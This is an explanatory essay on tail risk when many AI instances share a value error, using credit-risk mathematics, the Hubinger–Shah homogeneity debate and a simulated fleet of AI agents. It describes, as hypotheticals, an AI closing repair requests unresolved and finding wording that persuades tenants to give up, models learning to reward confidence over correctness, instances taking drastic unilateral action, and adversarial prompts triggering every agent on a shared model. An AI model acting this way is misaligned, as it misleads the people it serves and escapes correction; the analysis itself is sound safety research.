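# Tail risk and expected harm when many AI systems share the same value errors

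## What a correlated value error is

A value error is a mistake in what an AI system treats as good or worth doing. Value errors are correlated when many systems have the same one, usually because the systems run on a single trained model or learned from the same data and feedback. Correlation can make one very large failure far more likely without changing the expected harm, which is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It can therefore raise the tail risk, which is the probability and size of the rare outcomes with the largest harm. Similarly, a company that insures a thousand houses in a thousand towns may expect the same yearly claims as one that insures a thousand houses along one river, but only the riverside company can go bankrupt from a single flood.

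### Wrong values, wrong facts and slips

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict text, then adjust the weights using examples of good conduct and feedback on the network's answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (a reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the main network to produce answers that score highly. A system's value model is whatever it has learned that determines which outcomes or actions it prefers. This can be a separate reward model or a set of dispositions in the main network's weights. If the people comparing answers tended to favour confident ones over correct ones, the value model will rate confidence too highly, and more training against the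 same scores will strengthen that preference.

Suppose a landlord uses such a system to handle tenants' repair requests. It may wrongly treat a boiler as still under warranty, which is a factual mistake. It may enter flat 21 when booking a plumber for flat 12, which is a slip. Or it may have learned to treat closing requests as the goal, whether or not anyone has repaired anything, which is a value error. Checking the warranty document corrects the factual mistake, and rechecking the booking corrects the slip. Neither kind of check corrects the value error, because the system already has the information that the flat is still cold and closes the request anyway. A more capable system makes the problem worse because it finds out sooner which wording persuades tenants to give up. The same preference also affects how the system ranks its options for every leaking tap, complaint and contractor's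 invoice.

Anthropic draws a similar line in *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. These causes are hard to tell apart because an observer sees only the act. The system might have closed a request too early because it falsely believed that the plumber had already called. This difficulty is probably one reason researchers have measured shared factual and task errors much more often than shared value errors.

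A flaw that training introduces in one kind of case may turn up in others. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, developers teach Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even where that does not serve the person. The model might then come to treat covering itself as more important than meeting the person's needs, and that disposition could affect its conduct on subjects unrelated to emotions. There is experimental evidence for the general mechanism. Alignment researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents about the constitution, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved a model's results on alignment tests that looked nothing like the training material. These results concern values, or at least conduct that expresses them. They show good dispositions carrying over to distant situations, and it would be surprising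 if bad ones did not carry over too.

### Why instances share their errors

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it has to work with). In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model had no way to drift, because it is a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter (quoted in Willison, 2024). This keeps the model consistent, but it also means that if the file contains a value error, so does every instance that runs from it. Two instances may still give different answers, because their contexts differ and because the software usually chooses words partly at random, but they share the tendency to prefer the wrong thing.

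Models with different weights can also share errors if they learned from the same material. Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution a crucial part of the training process, and Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that its uses include producing synthetic training data and ranking responses. A flaw in the text, or in how the ranking applies it, can therefore enter every model that the company trains with it. The overlap between companies is looser. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists the usual sources: similar network designs, overlapping training data such as the web archive Common Crawl, and similar training methods. It rates the risk highest when all the agents in a system run on the same base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular products.

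Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, and they use existing models to write and grade training material. Several Claude models contributed to the constitution, which now helps shape their successors. A model is poor at spotting flaws it shares with the answers it grades, so this practice can preserve errors that an outsider would have caught. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes a related loop in which AI-generated text returns as training data and rarer, more context-specific expressions gradually disappear. A strong bias in one model or dataset can also spread through the products that depend on it.

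Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses duplicated errors in a passage about a Claude instance that finds evidence of massive financial fraud while working for a company. The instance could alert the authorities, refuse to continue, or complete the work. Anthropic wants Claude to be more cautious about drastic action than a human employee might be, partly because errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may then be harder to correct. An accountant who mistakes an unusual but lawful transaction for fraud harms one employer, but a model that is too ready to accuse will tend to make the accusation wherever it meets such a transaction. Elsewhere, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose its response as a policy for all of them. These passages explain a developer's reasoning but don't estimate how often copies err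 together.

### A thousand errors or none

Suppose 1,000 AI instances each have a 1% chance per year of acting on a value error, and each such error causes one unit of harm. If the instances err independently, about ten of them do so in an ordinary year. The count might be six in one year and fifteen in another, but fifty would be extremely unlikely. Now suppose the instances share the error so completely that each year either all 1,000 err or none does. The 1% is then the chance that the conditions that trigger the error occur that year. On average, 99 years out of 100 pass without harm, and the remaining year brings 1,000 units of it. The average loss is 1,000 units per century in both cases. An assessor needs to know whether the all-or-none population is nevertheless worse, by how much, and how closely real AI systems resemble it.

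Error correlation expresses how much more often two instances err together than they would if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means their errors are independent and 1 means they always err together. Most real populations presumably lie somewhere between. The scale is less objective than it looks. Jo (2026) showed in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement between models depends on how independence is defined and on which models and test questions are included. The example specifies both, but anyone measuring real systems has to choose them.

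Correlated errors need not happen at the same time. A failure is simultaneous when many errors take effect before anyone can notice and correct them. Suppose that in the bad year all 1,000 instances have the flaw, but they meet the cases that trigger it at times spread evenly over the year. About 19 instances will then err each week. If the developer notices the problem and replaces the model within a week of the first error, the harm stays at around 20 units. The common file helps here, because one repair reaches all the copies.

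The outcome is very different if one event triggers the flaw everywhere in an afternoon. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes how a single adversarial prompt, edge case or novel situation can trigger all the agents that share a model. A software update or a piece of news that reaches every instance might do the same. All 1,000 units of harm could then occur before anyone had read the first complaint. A shared value error is thus a common cause, a single fault that can make many components fail together, but how many fail before the repair depends on the triggers and on how quickly the error is corrected.

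### Hubinger's argument and the reply about fine-tuning

In alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the concern goes back to a 2020 argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger. Much of the discussion at the time was about how quickly AI would advance. Hubinger thought it was more important to ask how similar the advanced systems would be to one another, and above all whether they would all be aligned (have the intended goals) or misaligned to about the same degree. He called this similarity homogeneity and expected it largely for economic reasons.

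He argued that training an advanced system would take vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever had trained one could deploy many copies and would have little reason to train a new system for each use. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train a rival. A failed training run would be so expensive that those that did compete, such as a government unwilling to depend on a foreign system, would copy the method already known to work. Developers would then use the first systems to help build their successors, or build the successors directly on top of them, passing on whatever alignment properties the first systems had. Less careful developers would eventually be able to afford a system equivalent to the first, but by then the leading systems would be so far ahead that these later ones would pose little danger of catastrophe.

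Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned systems would be unlikely to exist side by side, and that much would depend on getting the first advanced system right. He also expected fewer warning signs before a large failure, and connected this with Paul Christiano's scenario of cascading failures among automated systems.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that one should always ask in what respect systems are homogeneous. Hubinger's economic reasons supported similar algorithms, but did not show that developers would use similar data for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a general model to a purpose. Shah expected alignment to depend heavily on that data, and developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in different ways for different tasks. He did expect systems to end up similarly aligned, but for the more hopeful reason that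 people would put effort into making them so. He also questioned the assumption that matters most for correlated value errors, that misaligned systems would all have the same wrong goal.

Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does, not whether it is trying to do what its users want. The two then found a deeper disagreement about whether training tends to produce systems that coherently pursue a goal of their own. A small amount of task-specific training will probably leave such a goal in place, but if a system is closer to a bundle of habits, different fine-tuning can give it different values.

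Much of the economic part of the forecast has come true. Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own applications and developer platform, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The businesses that build on them can change a model's persona and default behaviour with written instructions, within limits Anthropic sets, so thousands of different products can run on one set of weights. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* reports the same concentration across AI supply chains, where repeated licensing of a few base models carries their design choices into downstream products. Shah's objection is therefore weak for instances of a single model, because there is often no separate fine-tuning to make their values differ.

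Values can differ even between models from one company. Anthropic has specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution. Anthropic researchers who compared the values its models express in their responses also note that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training, along with many other fine-tuning decisions. However, a comparison of expressed values cannot show whether the models' errors also differ, so that one model would behave well where another fails.

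Economists and computer scientists who study hiring and lending have raised a similar concern about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Later work found evidence that systems built on the same pre-trained components also tend to exclude the same people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which institutions all use the same model and its errors become perfectly correlated across them. This research concerns predictions and selection decisions, and it applies to values only by analogy.

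*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere, and finds that considerations of agency count both for and against monoculture. It does conclude that a variety of algorithms is better on informational grounds, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. This condition also matters for AI values, because one carefully trained value model might err so much less often than a dozen hastily trained ones that it does less harm on average, even though its errors are shared. The example of the 1,000 instances gives both populations the same 1% chance of error to isolate the effect of correlation.

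An assessor therefore first calculates the average loss and the worst cases, checks whether sharing errors also changes the average, and measures how much real systems share errors. The assessor then finds out whether errors occurring at the same time cause additional harm, because backups fail along with the systems they back up, because there is no dissent, or because one failure sets off others. Finally, the assessor decides how much weight to give the worst cases and what to change.

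## Calculating the average loss and the worst cases

The calculation uses the number of instances (n), the chance that each acts on a value error within the year (p), and the error correlation (r). In the running example, n is 1,000 and p is 1%. The average depends only on n and p, while the spread around it depends on all three. To estimate how bad the worst years are, the assessor must also choose a shape for the distribution.

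Most of the mathematics comes from credit risk, where analysts treat a portfolio of loans as a set of borrowers who each either default or repay. It also applies to value errors, because each error either happens or does not. The figures collected by credit analysts can't be used to estimate value errors, because how companies go bankrupt is not evidence of how AI values fail.

### Why correlation leaves the average alone

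Each instance gets a score of 1 if it errs during the year and 0 if it does not. The average score of one instance is p, or 0.01. The number of errors is the sum of the scores, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the scores depend on each other. The expected number of errors is therefore np, or 10, for every value of r.

Correlation concentrates errors in fewer years without changing the average number per year. For example, consider two instances that each have a 1% chance of erring in a given year. If they err independently, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one errs and a 0.01% chance that both do, so the average is 0.0198 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.02 errors a year. If they share the error completely, both err in 1% of years, and the average is also 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

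The expected harm is then 10 units a year. This assumes that each error causes one unit of harm regardless of how many others occur at the same time, and that sharing a model does not change p. Either assumption can fail, and the average would then change too.

### How correlation widens the spread

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the errors themselves. For the score of a single instance the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.0099. For the sum of many scores, one adds up the variances of the individual scores and then adds a covariance for every ordered pair of instances, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. By the definition of correlation, each covariance is r times p(1 − p). With n instances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, the total comes to

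Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, start from the chance that two given borrowers default together, which is p² + rp(1 − p), and their equations lead to the same formula. For AI instances with r at 0.1, the joint chance means that two given instances both err in 0.109% of years, about eleven times as often as if they were independent. If one has erred, the chance that the other has too is 10.9% instead of 1%.

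In the running example, the variance is 9.9 at r = 0, 998.9 at r = 0.1, and 9,900 at r = 1, which gives standard deviations of about 3.1, 31.6 and 99.5 errors. At r = 0, the number of errors stays fairly close to the average of 10, while at r = 1 the same average can only come from long quiet periods and an occasional disaster.

Very small correlations matter too, because a population of 1,000 has 999,000 ordered pairs. A correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance. At 0.01 the standard deviation is 10.4, more than three times its value under independence, so an estimate of r for real models needs to be accurate near zero. *Graphical models for correlated defaults* (2008) shows the same sensitivity in credit. It plots the loss distribution for 125 firms, each with a 5% chance of default, at correlations between 0.01 and 0.07, and the probability of large losses rises visibly even over this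 narrow range.

Adding instances does not solve the problem. With a million independent instances, the average would be 10,000 errors a year and the standard deviation about 100, so the total would vary little from year to year. At r = 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 31,500, three times the average. At that value of r, once the population is large enough, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of instances.

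Because a variance cannot be negative, r cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.001 for 1,000 instances. At that limit, exactly ten instances err every year. The errors of two systems can tend to offset each other, but in a large population r can be only slightly negative.

### A hidden error rate

A correlation of 0.1 could arise if each year has its own error rate, Q, which is the same for all instances and which nobody knows in advance. The rate varies because some years bring many of the cases that trigger a flaw and others bring hardly any. Given the year's rate, the instances err independently. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli mixture model, and *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) uses it for borrowers who default independently given the state of the economy.

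The correlation follows in two steps. In a year with rate Q, two given instances both err with probability Q², so over all years the chance is the average of Q². If the errors were independent, the chance would be p². The difference between the average of Q² and the square of its mean is, by definition, the variance of Q. Dividing by p(1 − p) puts it on the scale from 0 to 1:

r = Var(Q) / [p(1 − p)]

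If the rate is 1% every year, its variance is zero and so is r. If the rate is 100% in one year out of a hundred and zero in the rest, r is 1. For r = 0.1, the rate must have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points around its mean of 1%. A rate cannot go below zero, so most years have to be better than average and a few much worse. Variation in the rate accounts for 990 of the total variance of 998.9, and chance in individual instances accounts for the remaining 8.9.

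So far, Q has varied because the world varies. But a model's weights are a fixed file that either contains the flaw or does not, so the 1% may describe what the assessor does not know. Engineers call uncertainty from chance aleatory and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. They warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence.

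Suppose the developer of a model thinks there is a 10% chance that the weights contain a flaw that gives each instance a 10% chance of erring per year, and a 90% chance that they contain no flaw. The average error rate is 1%, as before, and the variance of the rate is 0.0009, which gives an r of about 0.09. Someone who could tell from the weights whether the flaw exists would find no correlation, because the instances err independently in either case, at a rate of 10% or zero. The correlation exists only because the developer doesn't know whether the flaw is there. It still belongs in the developer's calculation, because the developer must decide whether to deploy the model without that knowledge, facing a 10% chance of about 100 errors and a 90% chance of none.

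The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building, where the gusts are random but engineers estimate their long-run statistics from limited records. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes two corresponding kinds of dependence. Failures can be "objectively" dependent, as when one storm cuts two power lines, or the estimates of their probabilities can be dependent because they rest on the same incomplete knowledge. Copies of the same AI model have both kinds of dependence. One piece of news can trigger failures in every copy, and one mistaken safety test can make the estimated probability of failure too low for every copy.

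How much a good record tells us depends on which kind dominates. If the 1% in the all-or-none population is the yearly chance of a triggering event, ten clean years prove little, since there was a 90% chance of them anyway, and the eleventh year is as dangerous as the first. If the 1% is instead the chance that the file contains a flaw that makes every instance err every year until someone replaces the file, one clean year rules the flaw out. Both readings give an expected 10 errors in the first year, but they call for different precautions. Testing can remove the danger from a flaw before deployment, but it can remove the danger from a triggering event only if the testers think of the trigger.

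### Two tails with the same average and correlation

Two accounts of the hidden rate can have the same average and correlation, such as p = 1% and r = 0.1, yet give vastly different chances of a catastrophe.

In the first model, a shared fault makes all 1,000 instances err together with probability s each year. Otherwise, each instance errs independently at a lower background rate q. The average error rate must be 1%, so s + (1 − s)q = 0.01. Two given instances must err together in 0.109% of years, so s + (1 − s)q² = 0.00109. Solving these equations gives q = 0.9% and s = 0.101%, which means total failure about once in a thousand years. On average, total failures contribute 1.01 errors a year and ordinary years contribute 8.99, for the required total of 10.

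In the second account the rate follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, α and β. Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado, in *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, give its mean as α/(α + β) and its correlation as 1/(α + β + 1). For the running example this makes α 0.09 and β 8.91. The chance that all 1,000 instances err is then a product of 1,000 fractions:

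0.09/9 × 1.09/10 × 2.09/11 × … × 999.09/1,008

Under a beta distribution, the probability of total failure is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴, so an assessor who assumed that distribution would dismiss total failure as impossible. An assessor who assumed a shared fault, with the same average and correlation, would expect total failure about once a millennium.

The first fraction, 1%, is the chance that a given instance errs, and the second, 10.9%, is the chance that another errs given that the first has. Both accounts give these same two numbers because p and r fix them. The accounts differ on the third fraction, the chance that a third instance errs given that two have. It is 19% under the beta distribution but 93% under the shared fault, because two errors together are already strong evidence that the fault has occurred. The next fraction under the shared fault is 99.9%. Correlation describes only pairs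 of instances, while a catastrophe depends on triples, quadruples and so on up to all 1,000. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* states formally that the probabilities of every possible number of defaults correspond one-to-one with the moments of the hidden rate (the averages of Q, Q², Q³ and so on). The average and the correlation supply only the first two moments.

Which account is more dangerous depends on the number of errors considered. The chance of more than 100 errors in a year is about 2.6% under the beta distribution but only 0.1% under the shared fault. The chance of more than 500 is about 0.005% under the beta distribution and still 0.1% under the shared fault.

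Fontana and colleagues described every possible distribution of the number of defaults for a given average and correlation, and proved that each is a blend of extreme distributions that put all their probability on at most three outcomes. These extreme distributions can be used to find the best and worst cases that the average and correlation allow. In the running example, the chance of total failure can be as low as zero and no higher than about 0.102%, so the shared fault is almost the worst possible case. An assessor who knows only p and r should report that range, because a single figure would depend on an unchecked assumption about the distribution's shape.

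Credit markets offer some evidence on which shapes occur in practice. Mori and colleagues used the prices of insurance against losses on fifty Japanese companies on 30 August 2005 to infer the distribution of defaults that investors expected. They compared it with three standard models set to the same default probability (1.65%) and correlation (6.55%). In two of these, the beta model and one built on the normal distribution, the probability fell steadily as the number of defaults rose. In the third, once three companies had defaulted, practically all the others followed, which produced a second hump at fifty defaults. The inferred distribution matched none of the three models. Its second hump was somewhere between ten and seventeen defaults, as though investors expected defaults to spread to some companies and then stop. These prices came from one market on one day and concerned loans, but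 they count against routinely assuming a smooth curve. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) adds that models built on the normal distribution typically underestimate how strongly asset returns move together in extreme conditions, and that default data are too scarce to estimate dependence well.

A good record would not reveal the shared fault either. In 99.9% of years, the population with this fault looks like 1,000 independent instances with an error rate of 0.9%. There is a 98% chance that the fault never occurs in twenty years, and a statistician with data from such a period would conclude that the errors were independent. The beta population is easier to recognise because about two-thirds of its years pass with no errors.

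### Quantile loss and expected shortfall

A list of 1,001 probabilities is too much to base a decision on, so risk managers condense the tail into one or two figures. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies the two standard ones to AI. The first is the quantile loss, known in finance as Value at Risk. At the 99% level, it is the smallest amount that the year's loss has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. The second is expected shortfall, the average loss in a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Expected shortfall at level τ is the integral of the quantile loss over all levels from τ to 1, divided by 1 − τ.

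For the four populations discussed so far, the figures in units of harm per year are:

| | Independent (r = 0) | One shared fault (r = 0.1) | Beta-distributed rate (r = 0.1) | All or none (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 99.5 |
| Quantile loss, 99% level | 18 | 17 | about 160 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 19 | 117 | about 230 | 1,000 |
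| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 22 | 1,000 | about 380 | 1,000 |

The quantile loss row misleadingly ranks the all-or-none population as the safest of the four, with a loss of zero, because 99 years out of 100 pass without harm and the measure ignores the losses beyond that point. Raising the level from 99% to 99.1% increases that loss from 0 to 1,000. The shared fault also looks slightly safer than independence, since its background rate is lower and the disaster lies beyond the cut-off. Expected shortfall accounts for the disasters in both cases because it averages over everything past the cut-off.

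Quantile loss can also mislead an assessor who adds up risks from several sources. For example, two unrelated hazards might each have a 0.9% chance per year of causing 1,000 units of harm. Each has a 99% quantile loss of zero on its own. But the chance that at least one occurs is about 1.8%, so their joint quantile loss is 1,000, more than the sum of the separate losses. Expected shortfall does not have this defect, because the expected shortfall of a combination is never more than the sum of the shortfalls of its parts.

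The comparison still depends on the cutoff. Over the worst 1% of years, the beta population has about twice the expected shortfall of the shared-fault population, but over the worst 0.1% it has well under half. An assessor should therefore report expected shortfall at more than one cutoff, and how much weight to give the rarest cases is a separate decision.

All these figures also depend on the assumed shape of the tail. AI systems have few records to fit a shape to, so Perrier suggests borrowing one from a comparable process. In his logistics example, he starts from the known behaviour of conventional warehouse machinery and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, drawn from a distribution with a heavier tail. Experts set that probability at first and revise it as data on the AI system arrive. This is a sensible way to begin, but for shared value errors the estimate depends almost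 entirely on that small probability, and conventional warehouse machinery has no comparable fault to base it on.

### A simulated fleet of AI agents

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, simulated a fleet of AI agents that handle customer requests. These agents can take actions such as moving money or editing records, and each session has twelve steps at which an agent could do harm. In about 3% of sessions, an attack changes the agent's behaviour. The chance of a financially harmful action at each step then rises from 0.4% to 18%, and the resulting damage becomes larger and harder to reverse. Agents on the same base model share a hidden factor that affects their exposure to attacks.

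They then calculated how much capital each agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. The expected loss is $59 per agent, but an agent on its own needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the requirement falls to $153 each, because some agents' bad sessions coincide with others' good sessions. If the 256 agents share a base model, it falls only to $782 each. The expected loss for the whole fleet is about $15,000 in both cases, but sharing a model raises the capital requirement from about $39,000 to about $200,000, roughly five times as much. Pooling still helps when agents share a model because their losses remain partly independent.

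Nagaraj and Lee say that their parameters are illustrative and their results should not be read as forecasts. They don't specify whether the 99% capital figure is a quantile loss or an expected shortfall. The harm in the simulation comes from outside attacks, so it is not evidence about value errors, although a flaw in a shared value model would enter the calculation in the same way. The strength of their hidden factor, 0.55, is a correlation between underlying variables that trigger an attack when they cross a threshold. At a 3% attack rate, it produces a correlation of only about 0.2 between the attacks themselves, so using 0.55 as the error correlation in the variance formula would overstate the spread.

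Another part of the simulation shows that a regulator's choice of measure can determine whether it approves a system. When Nagaraj and Lee included irreversible transfers, typically of around $80,000, the 99% quantile loss for a single session was about $17,000 and the expected shortfall was about $166,000. After they strengthened human review and the ability to reverse actions, the quantile loss fell below $2,500, the limit they had set as acceptable. The expected shortfall stayed above that limit because these safeguards made the large transfers rarer but not smaller.

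They also raised the strength of the hidden factor from 0.55 to 0.80 and rechecked their limits for single sessions. None of the limits failed, because strengthening the factor changes how often sessions go wrong together but not the range of losses in any single session. Testing agents one at a time, however thoroughly, therefore cannot detect correlation. Detecting it requires a limit on the losses of the whole fleet.

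Nagaraj and Lee prove that as a fleet grows very large, the expected shortfall per agent approaches a floor above the expected loss. In their example, a shock that adds one unit of loss per agent strikes in 3% of periods, and each agent also independently causes 0.15 units of harm on average. The expected loss per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The shock is present in three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods, while the independent harms average out across the fleet, so the expected shortfall approaches 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, and doubling the fleet again would leave it at about that level.

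## Checking whether correlation changes the average too

In the running example, the expected harm stays at 10 units a year at every level of correlation, but only under three conditions. The total harm must be the sum of what each error would have done alone. Each instance's error rate must stay at 1% whether or not it shares a model with the others. And an error must do no more damage, on average, in a year with many errors than in a year with few. If any of these conditions fails, correlation can also raise or lower the average.

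### When harm grows faster than the number of errors

Harm is convex if doubling the number of simultaneous errors more than doubles the harm. A landlord can find hotel rooms for five tenants who lose their heating, but not for a thousand who lose it in the same week. Later sections examine lost backups, missing objections and cascades, all of which can make harm convex.

Under one simple convex rule, harm equals the square of the number of errors, so ten errors cause 100 units and 1,000 errors cause a million. The expected harm is then the variance of the number of errors plus the square of its mean. The mean is ten whatever the correlation, so only the variance changes. With independent instances, the expected harm is 9.9 + 100, or about 110 units a year. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about 1,100. If all the instances err together or not at all, there is a 1% chance of a million units,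 so the expected harm is 10,000.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of the function's values is never less than its value at the average input. Suppose that instead of ten errors for certain, there is an even chance of none or twenty. Under the squared rule, harm falls by 100 units if there are none and rises by 300 if there are twenty, so the expected harm rises from 100 to 200.

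Jensen's inequality compares an uncertain number of errors with a certain one. Comparing two uncertain numbers takes a further step, which Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out for two people at risk of death. For two AI instances, let h(k) be the harm when k of them err, and let P be the chance that both do. Then

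Expected harm = h(0) + 2p[h(1) − h(0)] + P[h(2) − 2h(1) + h(0)]

With p fixed, correlation affects expected harm only through P. The last bracket is the harm the second error adds minus the harm the first adds. It is zero if harms add, positive if harm is convex, and negative if the second error mostly repeats damage already done. Under the squared rule with p at 1%, the expected harm is 0.0202 if the two instances are independent and 0.04 if they always err together.

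With more than two instances, the correlation between pairs does not determine the average harm, just as it does not determine the tail. This does not show under the squared rule, where expected harm depends only on the mean and variance of the number of errors. If harm is instead the cube of the number of errors, the two populations from the previous section with a correlation of 0.1 have different expected harms, about 1.01 million units with the rare shared fault and 210,000 with the beta-distributed rate. Raising the beta population's correlation to 0.15 increases its expected harm to only about 430,000, so a population with a lower correlation can have a higher expected harm.

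An assessor who knows that harm is convex, but not how the errors depend on each other, can still put limits on the expected harm. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least the harm from exactly ten errors. A convex curve lies on or below the straight line from no harm at zero errors to the harm from 1,000 errors, so the expected harm is at most 1% of the harm from a total failure. Full correlation, where either all the systems err or none do, reaches this upper limit, so it is the worst case for every convex harm. If harm is the square of the number of errors, the limits are 100 and 10,000.

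The size of the effect depends on how steeply harm rises. Squaring implies that each error in a total failure does a thousand times as much damage as a lone error, which few uses of AI would justify. If instead each error beyond the fiftieth in a year does three units of harm rather than one, because the people who fix errors can no longer keep up, the expected harm is 10 units for independent instances, 11.9 with the rare shared fault and 29 for the all-or-none population. Going from independent instances to the all-or-none population then nearly triples the expected harm, compared with a hundredfold increase under squaring.

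### When a single error is enough

Some harm can happen only once. If one instance publishes a company's confidential medical records, 999 others that publish the same files add little. Correlation lowers the expected harm in such cases because it concentrates the errors in fewer years. Suppose each of 1,000 instances has a 0.1% chance per year of such an error. (At the usual 1%, independent instances would almost certainly produce at least one.) The chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the instances err independently, but 0.1% if they all err together or not at all.

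The opposite structure is a disaster that happens only if every instance fails, as when several systems check the same decision. For 1,000 instances with a 0.1% error rate, the three structures compare as follows:

| How errors combine | Result if independent | Result if all or none | Effect of full correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms add | 1 unit expected | 1 unit expected | None |
| All must fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ chance of disaster | 0.1% chance of disaster | Much worse |
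| Any one suffices | 63% chance of disaster | 0.1% chance of disaster | Much better |

The same change in dependence can make one bad outcome more likely and another less likely. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another a 1 in 4 chance. If the risks are independent, both die with probability 1/8 and at least one dies with probability 5/8. If the risks overlap as much as possible, these probabilities become 2/8 and 4/8. The expected number of deaths is 3/4 either way, so whether the overlap is an improvement depends on which outcome matters.

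In reliability engineering, a series system works only while all its parts work, and a parallel system works while any part works. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025) notes that, without further assumptions, dependence between parts can make either kind more or less reliable. For example, if exactly one of the 1,000 instances erred every year, each would still have a 0.1% error rate, but a disaster that needs only one error would be certain.

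When dependence comes from a hidden yearly error rate Q, it always makes both error-free years and total failures more common. In a year with rate Q, the chance that no instance errs is (1 − Q)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the chance that all of them err is Q¹⁰⁰⁰. Both are convex functions of Q, so by Jensen's inequality, variation in Q raises their averages.

The size of the benefit again depends on the shape of the distribution. With an error rate of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.1, the chance of at least one error is about 4% if the rate follows a beta distribution. If the correlation comes from a rare shared fault, the chance is 59%, only slightly lower than under independence, because the instances still err independently at almost the same rate in years when the fault does not occur. An assessor should not rely on correlation for protection without knowing its source.

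The any-one-suffices case also arises when well-meaning agents judge differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who can each start an initiative that affects all the others. Even if every agent cares only about the common good, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should when each acts on its own judgment, because the agent who most overestimates its value can start it alone. The result is theoretical, but it is close to the case of value errors because the mistake can be about whether something is worth doing. Copies of one model that saw the same evidence and judged it alike would behave as a single agent and avoid the problem. Real copies avoid it only partly, since their answers still vary. If their shared judgment favours a harmful initiative, they can start it even without an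 outlier.

The additive case has a counterpart in alignment research. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. One instance handling repair requests may well meet this condition, but a thousand copies with a common trigger may not, because the condition has to hold for the whole population over the time it takes to fix the system.

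### When sharing a model changes the error rate

A shared model may be more carefully trained than the separate ones it replaces. Suppose this halves the error rate to 0.5%. If harms add, the expected harm falls from 10 units to 5, even if the instances always err together. If harm is the square of the number of errors, the expected harm is still 5,000 units when the instances all err together, compared with 110 for independent instances at the original 1%. The shared model would have to err about 91 times less often than the separate models to match their expected harm. Under the milder rule, which adds extra harm after the fiftieth error, erring about three times less often would be enough.

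Whether sharing a model improves accuracy depends partly on how the model was made. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* simulates firms that hire from a pool of 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of their quality. In the simulation, firms did worst when they all relied on one ordinary estimate, better when each had its own, and best when they all used the average of the separate estimates. Averaging ten estimates removes about two-thirds of their independent noise, but none of a bias that all ten share. Similarly, feedback from more people should dilute the effect of individual quirks on a value model, but not the effect of a preference for confident answers that most of them have.

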